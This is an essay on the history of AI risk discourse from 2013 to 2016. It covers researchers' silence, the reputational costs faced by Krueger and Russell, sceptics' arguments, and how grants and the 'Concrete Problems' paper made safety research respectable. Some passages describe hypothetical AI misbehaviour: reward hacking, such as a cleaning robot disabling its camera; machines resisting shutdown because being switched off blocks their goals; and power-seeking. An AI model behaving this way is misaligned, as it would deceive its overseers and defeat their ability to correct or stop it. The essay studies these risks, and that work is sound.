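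Bengio thinks the obstacle was his view of himself. Most people want to believe that they are good and that their work is useful. A researcher who accepts that advanced AI could destroy humanity has to ask whether decades of their own work have contributed to that danger. It is much less painful to find a reassuring argument and keep working. Tenure and prizes may protect researchers from ridicule, but they don't make it any easier to regret a life's work. Bengio does not say that he feared his colleagues' opinions, and by 2019 he had little reason to, since he had just won the Turing Award.

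Bengio also gives a less psychological explanation in the same essay, which is that he believed the usual arguments for not worrying. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He thought the benefits would surely arrive long before the danger. He also thought future systems would probably work quite differently, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for them. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but was content not to study it himself.

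Bengio had given much the same reasons by 2016, so they were not excuses he made up afterwards. They appear in extracts from an interview that V_V (2016), a pseudonymous writer, posted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. Bengio said that people were grossly overestimating progress. He thought a machine rapidly rewriting itself into a superintelligence bore no resemblance to machine learning, in which a system improves slowly and in a narrow area by going through millions of examples. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment. But when asked about the eventual consequences of AI, he said, "We ought to be talking about these things."

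The interview supports his claim that he was sincere, but the only evidence that he was looking away is his memory. He wrote the essay within months of changing his mind, when he may have been inclined to judge his earlier self harshly. His self-image also can't have been enough to stop him from changing his mind. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, then grew increasingly impressed. His work was still at stake, but he no longer believed that the danger was remote. By August 2023 he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and was warning about it in public.

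### The fear of a false alarm

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested experimentally whether people keep quiet about dangers to protect their reputations. They ran ten studies with 5,342 participants in total, focusing on disasters that are unlikely but very large. Someone who warns of such a disaster will probably look wrong afterwards, even if the warning was sensible.

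In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who believed there was a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. The researchers told half of them that their names would be public and the other half that they would be anonymous, and assured everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in public and 5.25 anonymously. Concern about blame differed more, averaging 4.12 in public and 2.90 anonymously. Anonymity had a moderate effect on willingness to warn, and the average participant was still more willing than not to warn under their own name.

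Another study separated the size of a disaster from its probability. The researchers asked 539 Americans to imagine a storm. For some of them it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the others it was 99% likely to kill one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same:

0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

But someone who warns of the first storm has a 99% chance of seeing nothing happen. When the storm was unlikely, participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous (3.67 against 3.24) and expected more blame (4.39 against 3.65). A Chinese sample of 381 people was more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they warned of. When 498 elected local officials in the United States imagined warning of a loss of revenue, they also preferred anonymity more strongly if the loss was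 unlikely, though by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

In the most relevant study, 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences imagined warning the government and the public, over the next five years, about two risks from advanced AI. The risks were equally important to prepare for, but one was unlikely and severe, while the other was likely and only moderately severe. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely, severe risk (3.56 versus 2.96).

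Caviola and colleagues found that people were more reluctant to warn of a risk when they would be the only one doing so, and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence for it. Both conditions applied to a machine learning student in 2013, who knew of few respected researchers giving the same warning and had only arguments to offer, with no dangerous machine to show anyone. The team also simulated how such silence might end. The people who were most convinced, or who cared least about their reputations, spoke first, and each of them made it easier for the next person to speak.

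The participants' fear of blame was reasonable. In one study, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn less justified when the disaster had not happened, although the outcome is weak evidence of whether the warning was wise. People were more forgiving of a warner who had clearly said the disaster was unlikely. The team's main remedy is a system that lets experts warn anonymously.

Such a system might not have helped in 2013. Participants in the first study knew that decision-makers would listen to an anonymous expert, but an anonymous essay about superintelligence would have been easy to ignore. Price and his colleagues tried the opposite approach of attaching distinguished names to the subject.

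The experiments are weaker evidence about the 2010s in other respects too. Participants said what they would do in an imaginary situation, and many people who say they would give a warning would never do it. The study of AI researchers compared worries about two kinds of warning, and did not measure whether anyone had kept quiet. It also came out in 2024, after Hinton and others had made such warnings familiar. Participants were thinking about blame from society after a disaster failed to happen, but someone who predicted in 2013 that AI might be catastrophic in 2040 could not be proved wrong for decades. The immediate risk was that colleagues would think the prediction silly. The experimenters also told participants what to believe about the virus and the storm, so the results don't show how many machine learning researchers believed that AI was dangerous.

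### Honest disbelief

Perhaps most machine learning researchers said nothing about AI risk because they saw little reason to worry, rather than because social pressure led them to avoid the subject. A researcher might have thought, for example, that AGI was a century away and that the arguments for catastrophe were poor.

Disbelief was reasonable for much of the period. Before 2012, image recognition worked badly, and no program could hold a sensible conversation. Krueger did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime at that point, although he already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off. Russell said in 2014 that the case for putting off the question was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier. According to Selman, many researchers changed their minds in the five years after the AAAI panel mainly because machine perception was finally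 starting to work.

A researcher could also have believed the danger was possible without thinking it was a scientist's job to announce it. Bengio recounts a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about whether a nuclear chain reaction could be made to work. Fermi gave it about a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Machine learning researchers were used to settling questions by experiment and had been trained to be conservative in Fermi's way. No safe experiment can establish whether a future machine would kill everyone, and many of them gave little weight to arguments they could not test. This may be a bad way to make decisions about catastrophes, as Szilard would have thought, but it isn't necessarily cowardly.

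LeCun's disbelief hardly changed even as the opposite view became much more socially acceptable. In April 2017 he said that researchers were still decades away from machines that matched human intelligence, and that robots running amok were even less likely, as Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*. Years later, after Hinton and Bengio had made such warnings respectable, he told the Wall Street Journal that the threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. In January 2026 he was still arguing that the industry's reliance on large language models was a dead end, according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry*. He worked for Facebook, later Meta, for most of that time, and the company had its own reasons to reassure the public, but he never seemed reluctant to annoy people.

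Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry. But someone can worry about extinction and still put another problem first.

### Telling fear from disbelief

The most direct way to test whether fear or disbelief kept researchers quiet is to compare their public statements with what they said anonymously. If they were afraid, they should express more worry when they can't be identified, and if they simply disbelieved, the two should match. Surveys can partly make this comparison. They can also test for pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each thinks that most others reject it. Krueger's early assumption that other researchers must have good reasons for not worrying is the kind of guess that sustains pluralistic ignorance.

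Fear of losing a job or a reference should silence students more than tenured professors, whereas disbelief should be about as common in both groups unless they assess the evidence differently. Other fields show the pattern we would expect from fear. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health*, an essay by a researcher who thinks scientists have understated environmental dangers, claims that only the most secure of them have been able to call consistently for fundamental change. The early AI warnings also came mostly from people in secure positions. But such people are more likely to be famous, and a famous person's warning is more likely to survive in the record, so the pattern would look similar even if students had been just as outspoken.

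McAllester told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines designing better machines would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario", so his email about a possible "chain reaction" doesn't show that he had hidden his real opinion behind the panel's report. An established professor could evidently disagree with the profession's prevailing view in public.

It is hard to tell from when researchers began discussing AI risk whether they had kept quiet out of fear or disbelief. Those who were afraid should have started talking when warnings became less risky for their careers, and those who disbelieved when AI became more impressive, but both changes happened in the same few years after 2012. The best cases for separating the two explanations are people whose position was secure throughout, such as Bengio, who changed his mind mainly because of what the systems could do.

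Fear may also have contributed to disbelief. If a subject is disreputable, few good researchers will read about it, and those who don't will sincerely believe that it has no merit. An anonymous survey would record their disbelief but would not show that stigma had helped to cause it. Showing that would require knowing whether they had ever heard the arguments properly, and whether hearing them changed their views. The arguments were at least discussed in Bengio's laboratory. Krueger, commenting on the 2016 interview, wrote that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue", as had LeCun and Andrew Ng.

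## What did it cost to speak up between 2013 and 2016?

David Krueger has given the fullest account of being a student worried about AI risk in a leading deep learning laboratory. He published it in 2026, more than ten years after the events, and most of it relies on his memory. He now campaigns on the subject and thinks he has been proved right, which may affect how he remembers the people who disagreed with him. But he reproduces the email that began his longest argument, so part of the account is documented.

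### A student in Montreal

Krueger chose AI as his field in late 2012, after watching Hinton's online course on neural networks. He had assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, and in one afternoon he revised this to a couple of decades. As far as he knows, he was only the second person to enter the field largely out of fear of human extinction. When he arrived in Montreal the next year for a master's degree, he expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would look forward to machines replacing people, or wouldn't have thought about the risk, and he found that most of them hadn't thought about it.

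Krueger kept his views to himself at first, unsure how people would take them. He got strange looks during a conversation over drinks, which began only because a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and his labmates seemed surprised that he had an opinion at all.

The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and newspapers covered its argument. Bengio, who was one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the worry to people reading too much science fiction. He played it down on Radio Canada, then sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter on AI safety. Krueger replied on the list that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely", that the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, and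 that political change mattered even more than research. The thread grew to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

Krueger, a master's student, was contradicting his supervisor in front of people whom a future employer might ask about him. He recalls that at this stage almost everyone he spoke to about the danger mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. His email to the list gives a slightly different impression, since it said the study of such risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He may have been trying to sound more confident than he felt, but he evidently thought his colleagues would not find the claim absurd. A professor also took him seriously enough to write him eleven replies.

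By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, the stranger would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether they worried that AI might destroy the world, they said not really. He felt that people were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid hearing more. People may have been more polite partly because he now introduced himself as working on "AI safety", a research topic, and researchers are used to being civil about topics they would not choose themselves.

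Krueger went on to a doctorate and a post at Cambridge. *David Scott Krueger*, his page at the Quebec AI institute Mila, now lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal with a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, working on reducing the risk of extinction. The university where his labmates thought he was crazy later hired him to pursue the same concern. He may have missed better offers, but he doesn't describe any. He was also lucky in his supervisor. A student who sent that email to a less tolerant professor might have fared differently, and might never have published an account of it.

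### Stuart Russell and the Luddite Award

Russell had tenure at Berkeley and had co-written the field's standard textbook when he raised the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark argued in an article that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

Russell clearly knew about AI, but according to Krueger, deep learning researchers found another reason to discount him, which was that he belonged to "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, the older approach of programming machines with explicit symbols and rules. Russell's textbook did predate the rise of deep learning. But his argument was about machines that pursue the wrong objective, and a machine can do that whether people wrote its rules by hand or trained it on examples. The label let people dismiss the argument without answering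 it. It also lowered his standing, because deep learning researchers were quickly becoming the people whose opinions counted most in the field.

A more public insult came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology. ITIF gives an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms. In December 2015 it invited the public to choose among ten nominees, including "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse (ITIF, 2015). The other nominees included the campaign to ban killer robots, in which Russell was also active, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels.

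The alarmists won with 27% of the vote. In its announcement, ITIF (2016) named Hawking and Elon Musk but not Russell, and described the winners as a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". That description covered Russell, since The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* counted everyone who had signed an open letter about AI among the winners. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite, but he complained that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, who may then support less research.

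If Atkinson was right, a warning could cost a researcher's colleagues money, giving them a reason to resent it even if they had no opinion on superintelligence. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate. Their argument about funding was stronger than his, at least for those two years. They also objected that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide possible dangers to protect their funding.

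The award can hardly have hurt Russell. ITIF had no say over professorships. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published on a blog of the main professional society for computing, called the whole exercise "dumb". By 2019 Russell was directing a Berkeley research centre he had founded to work on AI risk.

### What the sceptics said

Several of the best-known people in AI responded to the warnings in public, and younger researchers learned from their responses which opinions were respectable. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted response in February 2015. He told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but he didn't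 know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison at a conference on 9 March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

Ng also pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He worried more that machines would displace workers faster than earlier waves of automation had.

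Yann LeCun objected to the idea that machines would want power. In an email interview, probably from late 2015, in Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said there was no reason for AI systems to have instincts such as self-preservation or jealousy unless people built them in. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and in any case decades away. It would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, he said, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no off switch. He then proposed building a specialised AI to destroy any malevolent general one, though he had marked the post as not really serious.

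In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ignored the joke and answered the rest. He pointed out that he and Bostrom also thought the danger was probably decades away. They weren't worried about malevolence either, but about a machine that harms people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

In December 2014, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued that the popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy, in an essay excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A calculator, for example, does arithmetic very well but never starts a calculation on its own. He also had evidence of how little the programs of the day could do. His institute offered a $50,000 prize for software that could pass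 an eighth-grade science test, and none of the more than 780 teams that took part scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an interview from October 2016, he agreed that AI could "absolutely" doom humanity over a thousand years or more, but he didn't want this to distract people from concerns about jobs and weapons.

In March 2016 Etzioni also had AAAI send an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for a long record of important work. The only question was when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni published the results that September. He treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon and concluded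 that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

The same month, a panel of 17 experts published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a long-running Stanford project. The panel included Etzioni and Milind Tambe, who had led a subgroup of the AAAI panel seven years earlier. They studied how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, from transport to health care. In the overview, which Stanford has reprinted as AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), they wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

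### Russell's charge of tribalism

Russell was still objecting to the panel's statement in October 2019. In his article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held human-level or superhuman AI to be impossible. He compared the panel to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Since the panel gave no argument, he suspected "tribalism", by which he meant an instinct to defend the field against anything that looked like an attack.

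Russell overstated the panel's claim, which was about superhuman robots, not human-level AI, and included the word "probably". Etzioni's survey also counts against him. Six months before the report came out, a quarter of the fellows who replied had answered "never", and they did so anonymously, with no public to reassure. So some members of the panel may simply have believed the claim. Tribalism could still explain why nobody on a panel of 17 thought it needed an argument.

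Russell had better answers to the individual sceptics. He told LeCun that nobody has to build in a wish to survive, because being switched off would stop a machine from achieving almost any objective. He told Ng that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought the comparison with Mars was wrong, since nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily to make AI more capable. But Ng had also said that he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively, and Russell himself had told GiveWell in 2014 that researchers lacked a framework for doing so.

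Russell replied to Etzioni sooner, in the autumn of 2016, with Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows only for a date and had inferred from it whether they saw a threat to humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni's reasoning put him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about the threat directly, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity, or even be an existential catastrophe.

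Etzioni had also printed some of the fellows' comments. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* records that one fellow called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI. The remark is better evidence of the risks to a career than the Luddite Award is, because AAAI fellows are the sort of people who write references and sit on grant panels. However, it was one fellow's opinion of a philosopher, and Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for quoting the comparison. Bostrom accepted the apology.

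### Looking for careers that suffered

The recorded harm from speaking up between 2013 and 2016 was all to people's reputations. There seems to be no documented case from those years of a named researcher losing a job or a grant because of an AI risk warning. Krueger does not say that he lost either, and Russell complains about bad arguments and name-calling.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because so few people were exposed. Suppose that ten students had given public warnings and that each had a 10% chance of losing a position as a result. The chance that none of them lost one would be

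0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so a historian would find no victims more than a third of the time, even though the risk was serious enough to put off a sensible student. Many losses of this kind would also have left no record.

The people with the most to lose were the least likely to be among the ten. Students could keep quiet if they thought a warning would lose them a good reference, or choose another subject if they found the whole atmosphere hostile, and either way they would have no grievance to report. Krueger's belief that he was only the second person to enter AI mainly because of extinction fits this, but it fits equally well if hardly anyone had heard the argument or found it convincing. The lack of reported punishment does make it unlikely that universities were openly punishing people for warnings, since those who spoke up were willing to describe how colleagues treated them.

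### Who could afford it

For a student, the main danger was losing the support of a few people nearby. Krueger could withstand strangers' contempt as long as his supervisors were still willing to teach him and vouch for him, and they evidently were.

Almost no researchers on the tenure track appear in this history. They needed good references as much as students did, and they faced a tenure decision within a few years, often with a family to support. Dafoe is the nearest example, but he was a political scientist, so computer scientists who disliked his article would have had little say in his promotion, much as AI researchers had little say in Hubert Dreyfus's. *Superintelligence* may even have helped someone in his position by giving political scientists a new subject.

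Tenured professors spoke more freely. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists about a dozen leading researchers who had expressed concern about superintelligence or expected it fairly soon, among them Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. The list isn't evidence that professors were braver than students, because it includes only full professors and well-respected scientists in industry. But one entry suggests that even they saw some risk in speaking up. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the idea of superhuman AI seriously since 2006. He first admitted that he risked "going out on a limb" among serious scientists, and joked that he hoped he counted as one, which suggests that he expected little worse than embarrassment.

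Company founders had the least to fear. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, Demis Hassabis and his co-founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google wanted what they had built and accepted their terms, while a student with the same worry got odd looks. Elon Musk was widely ridiculed for saying in October 2014 that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", but he still helped found OpenAI the following year.

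Outsiders such as Bostrom depended on people outside the AI field for their posts. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, his institute at Oxford began in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university, from a donor named Martin who had been deeply impressed by his talk of existential risk. The institute existed to study such dangers, so warning about them was part of Bostrom's job. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a New Yorker article about him, noted that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible or a distraction. This made it harder for him to persuade the field, but those researchers could not remove him from his post.

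## How did AI safety become a paid and respectable career?

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, which few people would have predicted for a dense philosophical book about hypothetical machines. Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*. In July 2015, Fortune (2015) opened an article about research grants by pointing out that Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking all feared AI might lead to disaster.

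The publicity helped worried students a little. In 2013 Krueger had to explain the argument to his labmates himself, and a year later they could read it in a newspaper. But an academic career depended much more on what senior AI researchers thought, and none of the famous endorsers could write a student's references. Researchers who thought the subject silly also now had journalists asking them about it.

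### Cover from senior names

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit led by Max Tegmark, brought many of those researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers barred the press and let nobody repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The scientific committee included DeepMind's three founders, Russell, Horvitz, Selman and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Most of the programme covered jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive. Superintelligence was given one afternoon, with Yudkowsky and Shane Legg on the panel. Six years earlier, AAAI had held a discussion of the subject without anyone from Yudkowsky's institute.

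Selman spoke in the same session, in a talk titled "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?" He had co-chaired the AAAI panel, so he could compare the two occasions, and he reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because of progress in machine perception. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs assuming that something else would supply the perception, and even Stanford's prize-winning driverless car of 2005 drove "blind". Selman admitted that the field had not expected deep learning to work and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. He also mentioned that commercial interest in the field was greater than ever before.

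Selman was an organiser addressing people he hoped to recruit, and "a good fraction" is only an impression. But he gave the talk eleven days before the first grant announcement, so the change he described can't have been a response to the grants.

He saw no consensus on what to do. He thought the field might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would struggle to restrict their underlying technologies, such as face recognition. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module to monitor it. He told his colleagues that these offered "many interesting research opportunities", which was easier for them to accept than a suggestion that their work was dangerous.

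The open letter that came out of the conference made the same kind of offer. It recommended research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Extinction and superintelligence came up only in a longer document attached to the letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price helped to found. AAAI later reprinted the letter in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI fellows.

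The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni among its prominent signatories. For much of the next two years, LeCun and Etzioni told the public not to worry. Bengio sent his laboratory an article criticising the letter. GiveWell's staff, who had attended the conference, were unsure how many signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. They reasoned in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that anyone who had signed without meaning to endorse such research could not have thought much about the question, which was itself a reason for concern.

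The letter was vague, which makes it poor evidence of what people believed but also made it useful to students. A doctoral student could now tell a sceptical supervisor that Hinton and the president of AAAI wanted more research on keeping AI under control. The list of prominent names identifies three signatories as graduate students, including Steinhardt and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Krueger was arguing about this letter when he told the Montreal mailing list that the study of such risks was becoming reputable. But the signatures protected only people who wanted to do research, and not a student who said that AI would "eat the earth", because Hinton had not agreed to that claim by signing.

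### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, most of it for technical work on AI (CSER, 2015). *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He had compared developing AI to summoning demons three months earlier, so the letter can't have been what first worried him, but it may have convinced him that there were respectable people to fund.

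About 300 teams and individuals applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. In July the Institute chose 37 projects and awarded them about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000. The average award was about $190,000 for up to three years, which was less than a big technology company would have paid a newly qualified AI specialist in one year.

Who won the grants mattered more than their size, because a young researcher could list on a CV an award that leaders of the field had also won. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received one to study how a learning system can detect that it is failing in a situation its designers didn't anticipate. Francesca Rossi, who presided over the field's main international conference, won another. Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, won one for work on robots that explain their decisions. Other winners studied autonomous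 weapons and the economics of automation, and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won a grant to work on superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy considered the programme the first explicit attempt to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety. A year earlier, Russell had told GiveWell that government funding was unlikely until researchers had a framework and some results. Now a private donor was funding the work without waiting for either. Open Philanthropy added money partly because its staff worried that good applicants who were turned down might give up on the subject.

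The programme was less successful at attracting the people who had the most options. Based on reviewers' comments, the Institute advised finalists that requests for under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped university overheads at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy's staff did not get to ask those applicants why they had withdrawn, but suspected that the application was too much work for the money. That is plausible, since companies were competing hard for the same people.

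### "Not much incentive to engage"

The grants had attracted many strong academics, but in the spring of 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, wrote that AI and machine learning "do not provide much incentive to engage with these issues", culturally or institutionally. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposed academic centres, further calls for proposals, workshops and fellowships as remedies.

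Karnofsky's staff had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, seeking out sceptics, and 25 had agreed. About three-quarters of these were tenure-track academics or senior people in company laboratories. Most had spent little time on the question but seemed broadly supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. The conversations probably make the field look more supportive than it was, because a few well-known researchers whom he suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk knew that he had money to give away. Still, they fit Russell's account, in which most researchers had simply been busy with other things.

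Karnofsky wanted the field's largest prospective funder to pay for research but not for warnings. He thought publicity about the risks had already produced exaggerated press coverage, which could lead to bad regulation and turn researchers against the subject. He was also wary of funding people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, because they would have "incentives to attract as much attention as possible".

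### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

That June, six researchers showed what such research might look like. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a machine learning system might cause an accident, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

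- The robot may cause side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- It may hack its reward. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera.
- People cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback which objects are rubbish and which are someone's phone.
- It has to explore to learn, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
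- It may meet conditions unlike those it trained in, such as a factory floor, and carry on confidently doing the wrong thing.

Machine learning researchers had already published a good deal on the last two. The first two came closer to Bostrom's argument, in which a machine does enormous damage while pursuing a harmless goal. The paper turned this into a problem that a student could work on. Suppose that s₀ is the state of the room when the robot starts and sᵢ is its state now. The designer could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for the distance between them:

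penalty = d(sᵢ, s₀)

A robot penalized for changes to a room would try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it, so the designer needs a better baseline. The amount of change measured also depends on how the room is described, since a spinning fan can count as either constantly changing or not changing at all.

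A student can do this work without an opinion on whether superintelligence is possible. The student can propose a baseline, test it in a simulation and show that it beats the previous one, and computer science reviewers know how to judge the result. Amodei and his co-authors also suggested experiments on existing systems. One was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test whether it could detect when noise or an unfamiliar accent was making it unreliable.

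"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) kept its distance from the people who had first warned of AI risk. It said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to needless speculation. It described Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's as part of a "Futurist Community" and called the work of Yudkowsky's institute more philosophical than its own. Yet it acknowledged that a researcher at Bostrom's institute had written about machines with a low impact on the world, and that reward hacking was a generalisation of what that community called wireheading. Some of the ideas were the same, but the field could accept the paper's vocabulary and its authors much more easily.

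Olah later confirmed that this was deliberate, in a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published. He said that many people did not take safety seriously at the time, so the paper was "almost a kind of political project". The idea was to collect problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spoke to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He now thinks the problems were not quite the right ones, but that the paper built a consensus that there was something real in the subject.

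He was looking back from a company that had benefited greatly from the field's new respectability, but the paper supports his account. Its acknowledgements name 29 people outside the author list, including Legg, Sutskever, Krueger and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, and thank the Brain team for encouraging publication. They also record that Musk's grant programme supported Christiano. The circle was small, as Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review applications to that programme, and he and Steinhardt were among its advisers.

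For researchers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly changed how it felt to describe their work. At a conference, they could now say they studied reward hacking and mention a paper from Google, without bringing up human extinction.

### Safety jobs

People planning a career in AI safety needed somewhere to work after their grants ran out. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Russell. Open Philanthropy's staff expected the Center to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and "potentially consider focusing their careers on it". They also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the work as part of machine learning. They estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

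Russell had tenure and already had about $340,000 from Musk's programme, so he risked little. Anca Dragan, one of his co-investigators, was an assistant professor who had yet to face a tenure decision. Her involvement suggests that safety research, at least at Berkeley and with this much money behind it, no longer obviously endangered a young professor's career. It doesn't show that an assistant professor could have warned of extinction just as safely.

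Open Philanthropy gave the Center another $200,000 in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a five-year renewal of nearly $12 million. The continued funding mattered to students, who needed to know that the money would still be there when they finished their doctorates.

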